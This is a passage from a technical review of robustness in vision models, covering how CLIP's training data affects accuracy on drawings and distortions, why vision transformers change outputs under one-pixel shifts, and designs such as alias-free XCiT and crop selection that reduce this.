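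In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that which models look more robust can depend on the test set used as the reference. They compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was held-out YFCC images.

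Their remedy is to use both references. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on pictures from the other source, the new baseline is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = a_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + a_2\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

which is a plane instead of a line. Web collections have no class labels, so they created some by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. They fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two. The table gives the average effective robustness of the LAION models in percentage points.

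| Shifted test set | ImageNet reference only | ImageNet and LAION references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also predicts accuracy much better than the line. On ImageNet-R, the line, which uses only ImageNet as a reference, explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, and the plane, which uses both references, explained 98%. The plane kept some of this advantage on publicly released CLIP models that Shi and colleagues had not used in the fit. When measured against the plane instead of the line, these models' effective robustness fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

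CLIP labels many more drawings correctly than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, whichever baseline is used. With the second baseline, CLIP's accuracy on drawings can be predicted from its accuracy on LAION's own pictures, some of which are drawings. We would expect this if exposure to similar images explained CLIP's results, but also if varied training taught general skills that help with both LAION pictures and unfamiliar ones. The method also requires knowing what every model trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

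Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, kept ImageNet as their only reference because most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust by that measure. They also found that the encoders of most of the robust zero-shot models have a few output components with far larger values than the rest. The non-robust models lack these components, including CLIP models trained on Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet pictures. So the distinction between robust and non-robust models probably isn't just a product of the chosen reference. But this correlation doesn't show whether variety or similarity produced the components.

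### Taking similar images out of the training data

The most direct test is to delete the similar images and train again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did so in 2023, using the embeddings of a trained CLIP model to measure similarity. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, rescaled to length 1. For each test image $t$, they found its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set:

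$$m(t) = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} e(t)\cdot e(x)$$

They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to some test image $t$ was greater than $m(t)$. Afterwards, no LAION image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's closest one. If CLIP did well on sketches only because LAION had closer matches, removing them should have lowered its accuracy to that of an ordinary ImageNet model.

One study tested this explanation by removing training images that closely resembled the test images and then training new CLIP models. It started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. Removing the 8.3 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% that an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard test would get. For ImageNet-R, removing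 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other four test sets, including ObjectNet, the study removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy on that set changed by less than half a percentage point.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images was not the main reason for CLIP's performance. They added that they had not removed whole styles of image. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they pruned similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects.

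A year later, a partly different team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) took up this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorting LAION by style instead of by closeness to particular test images. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether they kept fine texture (as photographs do) or simplified it (as drawings and graphics do). They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the remaining images, accepting only predictions confident enough to be right 98% of the time on a validation set. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they discarded the rest as uncertain.

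They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell to little more than half, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. Some rendition tests also include photographs. After Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed those, the gap widened, with 17.8% accuracy for training without renditions and 39.6% for training with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

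The seemingly contradictory results from 2023 and 2024 can both be true because the two experiments removed different images. The 2023 experiment removed the drawings most similar to the test images and left more than 11 million others. When the 2024 team ran its classifiers on that pruned training set, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. Having seen drawings at all therefore explains a large part of CLIP's accuracy on drawings, while having seen near copies of the test images explains little of it.

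Even so, a model that had seen almost no renditions labelled 22% of them correctly, and CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them when its training set had more photographs. On shifted sets of natural images, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as models trained on all of LAION. This result fits either explanation, since the training set still had many varied photographs.

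The 2023 experiment left open whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a smaller scale. The researchers trained CLIP models mainly on captioned ImageNet photographs and added images in other styles, such as clip art, paintings and infographics, while keeping the training sets comparable in size. They then tested how well each model labelled the same sketches.

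| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| none | 19.5% |
| other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| other styles, and sketches of some other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| other styles, and sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Accuracy rises by 24.8 points between the first and last rows. Adding varied styles without any sketches accounts for 10.6 of those points, which is good evidence that variety helps with a style missing from the added data, though clip art and simple doodles are fairly similar to sketches. The remaining 14.2 points required adding sketches.

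Training on sketches of the wrong classes lowered accuracy slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut: any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they used sketches of classes that were not possible answers, the shortcut no longer caused errors, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Variety did not help on Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles. CLIP failed there even after training on all the other styles, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to a lack of visual features shared between the doodles and the other images.

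These experiments used drawings, so they are less direct evidence about corruptions. People can sort drawings from photographs reasonably well, but blur and compression vary by degree, so a training set without them would be hard to build, and none of these teams tried. SigLIP 2 almost certainly saw far more damaged images in training than DINOv2 did, yet it makes more errors on ImageNet-C. This is some evidence that merely having such images in the training data is not enough to make a model robust to corruptions.

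### Distortions designed to be unfamiliar

Li and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They left the training data alone and invented six distortions that web images should rarely have:

- Mosaic divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with a patch of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
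- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes in the local average colour.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels. Li and colleagues set the hardest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance. They simplified the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 ImageNet photographs in each. Each photograph has 30 versions, for a total of about 131,000 test images.

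To check that the distortions really were unfamiliar, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through their embeddings. If the embeddings of the two collections have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

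In a CLIP model's embeddings, LAION-C was a distance of about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but a distance between averages can't show that a particular distortion is absent from the web. The Glitched distortion, for instance, is based on a publicly available program for making glitch art, so LAION may well have a few such pictures. Part of both distances may also come from differences between ImageNet photographs and LAION images that are unrelated to distortion.

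Li and colleagues also take the difficulty of LAION-C as evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to the models. That argument is weaker, because a distortion can make an image hard to recognize just by destroying information. At the highest levels, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

Fine-tuning a model on distorted images gives some idea of how much information the distortions leave. ViT-H, a large vision transformer trained as a CLIP model on two billion LAION image-text pairs and then on ImageNet labels, was fine-tuned on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. The table compares its accuracy before and after fine-tuning with that of people and of EVA-G, the best of the 58 vision models evaluated.

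| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

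Fine-tuning raised ViT-H's average accuracy over the six distortions from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy at the strongest level of Vertical Lines from 19.4% to 90.0%. Many of the distorted pictures it had misclassified therefore still contained enough information to identify them. Because ViT-H labelled 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly before fine-tuning, its loss of accuracy also approximates the share of labels that changed. Its accuracy on Mosaic was 45.2%, so at least 54.6% of the mosaics received a different label from the original photograph.

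The human results come from 19 students, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with small bonuses for high accuracy. They practised on other distortions first, so that the six in the test would be new to them. Each student saw only two of the six, so the "best person" column combines different people. That column averages 55.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 67.5% for EVA-G. The vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored above the average person, with 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images.

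Li and colleagues find this reassuring. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising distorted pictures. The best models now match or beat the best people on distortions they have probably never seen, so practice on those distortions probably isn't the reason. On this reading, web-scale training has taught the models something general, as supporters of varied pretraining claim.

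The same data also support the exposure explanation. Models that cope well with ImageNet-C, even at high severity, lose far more accuracy on LAION-C, and fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions improved a model that had already seen two billion images by about 30 points. That gain probably overstates the effect of ordinary exposure, because the fine-tuning concentrated on these distortions and 16 classes, whereas a web crawl has only the occasional blurred photograph. But it shows that seeing a distortion can help a great deal even after web-scale pretraining.

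EVA-G's lead over the best person comes entirely from Geometric Shapes, Stickers and Luminance Checkerboard. The best person did better on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that when shapes or stickers hide nearly the whole object, models use what is left of the background, such as a patch of water that suggests a boat. People and models also made their mistakes on different images. Their agreement scored roughly between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts. Matching human accuracy therefore gives little assurance that a model will fail only where a person would.

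Older corruption scores still have some use. Across 40 models, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties. If ImageNet-C measured only familiarity with blur and noise, its rankings would probably agree less with those from a test that uses mosaics and stickers, although larger and more accurate models may tend to do better on both.

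Web-scale data did not guarantee a better result on LAION-C either. A mid-sized vision transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%, while one of the same nominal size pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%. The two models also differed in training recipe and patch size, with the first using 16-pixel patches and the second 32-pixel patches.

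## The case that sensitivity to small shifts is built into the architecture

The variety and exposure explanations both attribute robustness to what a model saw in training. A third explanation attributes sensitivity to shifts to the network's design. A vision transformer cuts every image along the same grid of patches, whatever images it was trained on, so moving the camera by one pixel changes what falls into each patch. Proponents of this explanation accept that training data can make changes in the predicted label rarer, but think only a different design can rule them out. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* that adding shifted copies of images to the training set, or penalising a network during training when it responds to shifts, encourages stability without guaranteeing it.

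### One pixel through a vision transformer

Suppose a one-dimensional "image" has 12 pixels, all 0 except for two neighbours with the value 8, and is cut into patches of 4. A vision transformer multiplies the pixels in each patch by learned weights and sums the results to get the patch's vector, or token. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token here is a single number and the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the tokens as the bright pair moves to the right.

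| Shift in pixels | Patches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 8 / 8 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 32, 8, 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 / 8 8 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 0, 24, 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 8 8 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 0, 40, 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 8 8 / 0 0 0 0 | 0, 56, 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 8 / 8 0 0 0 | 0, 32, 8 |

After one pixel, the grid no longer splits the bright pair, and the tokens change from 32, 8, 0 to 0, 24, 0. Averaging the tokens would not remove the change, because their sum falls from 40 to 24. After four pixels, the original tokens return, one place further along. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an input with patches of length $L$ always has $L$ token versions under circular shifts, not counting those that differ only by a shift in token position. By the same reasoning, a two-dimensional image with 16-pixel patches has 16 × 16 =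 256 versions.

A real token has hundreds of entries and can keep most of the detail in its patch. Later layers can therefore learn that all 256 versions show the same dog, but they have to learn this in training because the architecture doesn't build it in.

Position codes cause a further change, even when the image moves by a whole patch. Suppose the network adds 1, 2 and 3 to the first, second and third tokens to mark their places. The unshifted tokens 32, 8 and 0 become 33, 10 and 3. After a four-pixel shift, the tokens 0, 32 and 8 become 1, 34 and 11, because the content moved but the codes did not. Some transformers encode only the distance between two tokens. Michaeli and Soudry note that such codes can handle whole-patch shifts, but that a one-pixel shift still changes the patches themselves.

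Later layers add aliasing. Suppose a row of 8 tokens carries a wave with 3 cycles across the image. Eight samples can represent up to 4 cycles, so the tokens represent this wave correctly. But the layers then apply nonlinear functions, which can create higher frequencies. Squaring, for example, turns a 3-cycle wave into a constant plus a 6-cycle wave. Sampled at only 8 points, 6 cycles look exactly like 2. If the image moves right by a third of the distance between tokens, this false 2-cycle pattern moves left by a whole token. Gruver and colleagues explain that aliased content generally moves by the wrong amount, and sometimes backwards.

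In a layer with one sample per pixel, this would matter only for shifts of a fraction of a pixel. After the patch step, one pixel is a fraction of the distance between tokens (a quarter in the example above, a sixteenth in many real models), so this also matters for whole-pixel shifts.

For classification, an ordinary vision transformer also has a class token, an extra vector that each attention layer updates with a weighted average of information from the patches. The weights depend on the patch tokens. The classifier uses only the final class token, so any difference caused by the shift that earlier layers have not cancelled affects the class scores, and the label changes if the top two scores were close enough.

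### Letting the image choose the grid

One remedy is to choose the grid's starting point based on the image's content. In the example, the network would compute the token lists for all four starting points and keep the one with the highest energy, say the largest sum of squares, which is 0, 56, 0. A circular shift by any whole number of pixels produces the same four lists, except that their tokens may move by whole patches, so the network always selects the same list up to such a move. Ding et al. and Rojas-Gomez et al. independently developed versions of this idea, and both also replaced the position codes with ones that account for the wrap-around.

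Under circular shifts, the change works as proved. Ding and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with and without it, and found that it raised consistency from 86.61% to 100% and accuracy from 75.52% to 76.37%.

The benefit nearly disappears under crop shifts. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues modified Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Their changes raised its consistency on ImageNet from 86.68% to 99.98% under circular shifts, but only from 92.41% to 93.24% under crop shifts, where they removed about one in nine label changes. The new pixels at the edge alter the tokens there and can also change which starting point the model chooses, which would change every token in the image.

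### Alias-Free ViT

Choosing the grid by content also does nothing about movements of a fraction of a pixel. Michaeli and Soudry therefore tried to remove the aliasing itself. They started from XCiT, an existing transformer that includes some convolutional layers, and replaced each part that broke equivariance:

- The patch step shrinks the image gradually, with a filter before each reduction that removes detail too fine for the next grid. A single filter before a 16-fold reduction would have destroyed most of the fine detail.
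- Each nonlinear activation works on a temporarily enlarged signal, and a filter removes the excess frequencies before the signal returns to its normal size.
- Normalisation divides all tokens in a layer by one shared number, where the usual method rescales each token separately.
- The position codes are gone. In a small version of XCiT, removing them even raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%.

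Attention needed a different solution. An attention layer computes three matrices from the tokens, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, each with a row for every token and a column for every channel. Ordinary attention forms $QK^\top$, which compares every token with every other, and applies a softmax to it. That softmax is another nonlinear function acting across positions. Michaeli and Soudry instead consider attention of the form

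$$Q\,f(K^\top V),$$

where $K^\top V$ compares channels with channels and $f$ can be any function of that table.

The table does not change when the image shifts. Each column of $K$ or $V$ lists one channel's values across the image, so a shift moves the columns of both matrices together. The entry for channels $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products of $K_a$ and $V_b$ at each position. If $K_a$ is 1, 2, 0 and $V_b$ is 3, 1, 0, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. Moving both one place to the right gives 0, 1, 2 and 0, 3, 1, and the sum is still 5.

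For fractional shifts the proof uses Fourier transforms, which describe a signal by its frequencies $\omega$. Parseval's theorem gives

$$(K^\top V)_{ab} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \hat K_a(\omega)\,\overline{\hat V_b(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. A shift by $\delta$ multiplies both transforms by the phase factor $e^{i\omega\delta}$. Conjugation reverses the sign of the exponent in the second one, so the product contains

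$$e^{i\omega\delta}\,e^{-i\omega\delta} = 1,$$

and the shift drops out of the integral. Since $K^\top V$ stays the same, $f(K^\top V)$ does too, even if $f$ includes a softmax. The columns of $Q$ move with the image, and multiplying them by a fixed matrix gives an output that also moves with it. XCiT's own attention uses $K^\top Q$ and multiplies the result by $V$, and the argument carries over unchanged. The class token joins only in the last few layers, where attention of the same kind keeps it constant under shifts.

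Michaeli and Soudry trained three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet: an ordinary one, one that chooses its grid by content, and an alias-free one. The table gives their results for circular shifts. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under all 169 shifts in a set. One set uses whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, and the other uses half-pixel steps of up to three pixels in each direction.

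| | Ordinary | Grid chosen by content | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without shifts | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 91.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 89.8 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel shifts | 70.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | 71.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

For 11.1% of all images, the ordinary model labels the unshifted image correctly but gets it wrong after at least one whole-pixel shift. The alias-free model reduces this to 0.5%, but its accuracy is 0.2 points lower. It also took 487 hours to train instead of 69 on the same eight graphics processors, mostly because of the extra filtering.

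The stability also carried over to new data. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the ordinary XCiT-Small had a whole-pixel consistency of 87.4% and the alias-free one 99.6%. This is an advantage over learned equivariance, which Gruver and colleagues found weakens on unfamiliar images.

Even this model could still change its label after a shift. It keeps GELU, a common activation function that creates frequencies without any upper limit, so the filter always misses some. A polynomial activation creates a limited range of frequencies, so an exact guarantee is possible. When Michaeli and Soudry used polynomials throughout a smaller alias-free XCiT, whole-pixel consistency reached 99.7%, with the remaining gap probably due to rounding errors, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 65.8%. The exact guarantee would also cover only circular shifts and an idealised form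 of interpolation.

To test more realistic movements, they measured worst-case accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels and under fractional shifts of up to one pixel with ordinary bilinear interpolation. The alias-free model did better on these tests than both the ordinary XCiT and the version that chooses its grid by content, as well as three other transformers, although its stability is not proven for either kind of shift. An ordinary ViT-Base lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but under fractional shifts it did better than the ordinary XCiT and two other transformers whose designs borrow from convolutional networks. Making a transformer more like a convolutional network therefore does not always make it more stable.

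XCiT-Small has about 26 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet. The experiment shows that a design change can remove most of the sensitivity in a model of that size. It doesn't show how much sensitivity there would be left to remove if the model had been trained on a billion web images.

### The patch grid in DINOv2 and DINOv3

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) provides more direct evidence about web-trained models by shifting the patch grid without changing the models. The task was segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and each model had a trained output layer on top of a DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder. Ercan ran each image four times, with the grid in its usual position, shifted half a patch across, shifted half a patch down, and shifted in both directions. Ercan then realigned the four outputs with the original pixels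 and averaged the scores.

If the grid affects the output, averaging over its position should cancel some of the errors. The table gives results for DINOv3 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the prediction and the correct answer is divided by the number labeled as that class in either, and the results are averaged over classes.

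| Method | Runs per image | mIoU | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual grid | 1 | 52.90 | 20.77 |
| random shifts smaller than a patch | 4 | 53.00 | 83.60 |
| whole-pixel shifts | 4 | 53.22 | 82.80 |
| four grid offsets | 4 | 53.53 | 87.52 |
| sixteen grid offsets | 16 | 53.58 | 347.16 |

Averaging four offsets gained 0.63 points and took 4.2 times as long, and using sixteen offsets added almost nothing more. Ercan presents the two kinds of image shift as generic alternatives and the remaining 0.31 points as the advantage of spacing the offsets evenly. But shifting the image also changes where the patches fall, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the patch grid from the general benefit of averaging.

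The gains varied by task and model. On ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, mIoU rose by 0.76 points for DINOv3 and 1.39 for DINOv2. The largest gain was for DINOv2 on matching the same point between two pictures, where accuracy rose from 24.43% to 28.18%. DINOv3 gained only about one point on that task.

Ercan expects the patch grid to matter most at the edges of objects, where a patch can contain both road and pavement and a small shift changes the proportions. The results moderately support this. With output layers trained on video game scenes and tested on Cityscapes, averaging raised DINOv3's overall score by 1.6% in relative terms and its score within five pixels of an edge by 3.2%. DINOv2's scores rose by 3.1% overall and 8.1% near edges.

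These average effects are small and, for most uses, would hardly justify running a model four times. But a gain in mIoU measures how much averaging helps, not how many pixels change label when the grid moves.

### What position codes leave behind

Position codes, the other possible source of trouble, also leave clear traces in web-trained encoders. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros et al., 2026) tested whether a linear model could predict a patch's position in the image from its embedding alone. The test used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, so the content offered few clues. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position, small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.86 and 0.97, while CLIP scored only 0.12.

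DINOv3's higher score is surprising, because its position codes rotate the queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between patches. Its developers chose and adjusted this scheme partly to keep absolute position out of the embeddings. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that position information was spread over many of DINOv2's channels in the early layers and faded later. In DINOv3, which applies its codes in every layer, this information grew stronger with depth. They also trained a single attention layer on a fixed random input and found that it could learn a map of absolute position from rotary codes alone.

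Replacing the codes with a penalty on attention between distant patches, and briefly training the encoder to reproduce its old embeddings, largely removed the effect. DINOv2's score fell from 0.86 to −0.06. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses a correction that takes less compute for DINOv3, whose patches can match merely because they lie in similar places. It feeds the encoder an image of pure noise, finds the main directions in which the resulting embeddings vary, and removes those directions from the embeddings of real images.

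The harm from this positional information depends on the classifier. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a linear segmentation layer on DINOv2, then shifted the test images with wrap-around. Its mIoU fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, so the layer had evidently learned to ignore position. They also trained a classifier on a few scribbled labels in microscope images of a nickel alloy. After the first round of labels, it scored 0.29 with DINOv2 and 0.57 with the modified encoder. With so few examples, a classifier can easily learn a false link between position and class. With more labels, the best scores were 0.69 with DINOv2 and 0.75 with the modified encoder.

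A model with a low position score can also be unstable. An ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored only 0.07 on the same test, but a similar, smaller one that Ding and colleagues trained changed its label in more than 13% of comparisons between an image and its shifted copy. The probe measures position information in the patch embeddings, but not how a shift changes the contents of the patches.

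### Average sensitivity and worst-case labels

Gruver and colleagues found that larger and more accurate transformers respond less to tiny shifts. This seems to contradict the architectural explanation, mostly because their local equivariance error, which averages squared rates of change, is being compared with worst-case accuracy.

A model can be less sensitive to shifts on average and still change more labels, even when the top class leads the runner-up by the same amount on every image. In an invented example, this lead is 1 on each of 100 images, and a shift to the right reduces it at a constant rate. In model A the rate is 0.1 per pixel for 99 images and 3 per pixel for the last one, so the average squared rate is about 0.10. In model B the rate is 0.4 per pixel for every image, so the average squared rate is 0.16. A one-pixel shift changes one of model A's labels and none of model B's.

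The difference is also large in real models. Ding and colleagues tested Twins, another transformer with local attention windows. Its accuracy was 80.57% on unshifted ImageNet images and fell only to 79.90% under random shifts of up to 15 pixels. When they tried 30 shifts on each of 2,000 images and kept the worst result for each, accuracy was 62.40%.

The averages still matter. In Gruver and colleagues' tests, the trend also held for how often labels stayed the same, so better models probably change fewer labels in ordinary use. Training can also rival design for larger movements. Researchers have built equivariance to rotations and reflections into transformers, as in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026), but when Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained transformer on rotated handwritten digits, its error rate was 1.14%, lower than that of several networks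 with rotation equivariance built in. The best of those networks had an error rate of 0.68%.

Learned stability can extend beyond the training examples. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on three-dimensional point clouds with a limited number of moved, rotated or rescaled copies. The networks were also fairly stable under larger changes than any in training. Their invariance was still only approximate, even though they had no patch grid or position codes to disrupt it.

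## Whether outputs stay the same under small shifts and rotations

In 2024, Shifman and Weiss measured how often web-trained encoders change their output when the view moves by a single pixel. They shifted the crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 1, 3, 5 and 9 pixels and tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs. For comparison, they included ImageNet-trained convolutional networks and AFC, a small ConvNeXt rebuilt to avoid aliasing.

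Their abstract reports that shifting an image by one pixel can significantly change its representation for about 40% of images. That figure comes from the retrieval test, which looks for the nearest image of the same class. Predicted labels changed far less often. In the table, "any shift" is the percentage of images whose label changed under at least one shift, and "random shift" is the percentage of individual shifts that changed the label.

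| Model | Accuracy | Nearest image changed, any 1-pixel shift | Label changed, any 1-pixel shift | Label changed, random 1-pixel shift | Label changed, any shift up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 53.67 | 13.55 | 5.50 | 30.22 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 34.42 | 5.65 | 2.08 | 14.35 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 42.99 | 14.63 | 5.56 | 34.75 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 37.58 | 6.55 | 2.40 | 15.84 |
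| AFC | 74.91 | 10.23 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 12.33 |

With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the nearest image for about 38% of photographs but the label for only about 6.5%. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 43% and 14.6%. Many of the retrieval changes are harmless. Shifman and Weiss computed DINOv2's embedding for 1,024 crops of one photograph of a baby with a lens cap, and found that the nearest image alternated between four pictures, all similar to the original. Which of the four came first would hardly matter to someone searching a photo collection, though it might matter a good deal for a robot that locates itself by finding the most similar stored photograph.

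The rate also depends on the dataset. On Places365, which contains photographs of scenes, a one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's nearest image for 25% of photographs, and a shift of up to nine pixels could change it for 63%.

When the maximum shift increased from one pixel to nine, the share of images for which at least one shift changed DINOv2's label rose from 6.55% to 15.84%. Much of that increase probably comes from the larger number of possible shifts, which rose from 8 to 360. The share of random shifts that changed the label rose less, from 2.4% to 4.1%.

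### Web-trained encoders against ImageNet models

DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images, changed its label about half as often as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with ordinary training on ImageNet labels, did slightly better than DINOv2 at nearly the same accuracy. Sampling error on 1,000 images is roughly 1.5 points for each of their figures, so the two models are effectively tied. This level of label stability therefore does not require pretraining on DINOv2's scale.

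Web-scale pretraining looks more useful among transformers. Shifting photographs by one pixel changed the nearest image for 62.8% of them in an ordinary vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, a far higher share than in either web-trained encoder. The models may also differ in size and training recipe, so this is only moderate evidence that the training data caused the difference.

OpenCLIP's label figures need particular care because it had a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, while DINOv2 had a linear probe. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the most similar labelled training images, so a shift that reorders those neighbours can change the result of a close vote. OpenCLIP's nearest image changed only slightly more often than DINOv2's (43% against 38%), but its label changed more than twice as often. This suggests that much of the difference in labels comes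 from the classifier, or from OpenCLIP's lower accuracy, rather than from a much less stable encoder. The 14.6% figure is not the rate for zero-shot CLIP, which Shifman and Weiss did not measure here.

Shifman and Weiss found that label stability rises somewhat with accuracy. This is probably because a model that is often wrong has more images near a boundary between classes, where a small change in the embedding is enough to change the label. DINOv2 was also less stable on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, than on ordinary ImageNet.

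AFC is the exception: it was less accurate than DINOv2 but changed its label less than half as often under a one-pixel shift. The fairest comparison is with ConvNeXt-T, the ordinary small network on which AFC is based. The label changed for 10.2% of images with ConvNeXt-T and 2.7% with AFC, and the nearest image changed for 41% and 10% respectively. For shifts this small, the redesign improved stability more than DINOv2's web-scale training did.

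AFC's advantage shrank as the shifts grew larger. For random shifts of up to nine pixels, AFC's predicted label stayed the same 96.6% of the time, compared with 96.3% for ConvNeXt-L and 95.9% for DINOv2. AFC's guarantees cover only circular shifts.

### Choosing a crop that moves with the scene

Shifman and Weiss also proposed a remedy that needs no retraining, called Robust Inference by Crop Selection. It slides a small window over the photograph, scores every possible crop, and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. They try to give the network exactly the same pixels before and after a shift, rather than make the network insensitive to shifts.

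Suppose the best crop contains most of a bee. If the camera turns by one pixel, the bee moves, but the photograph still contains a crop with the same pixels and the same score. Unless a new crop at the edge scores higher, the method selects the same crop again, and the network receives the same input and produces the same output.

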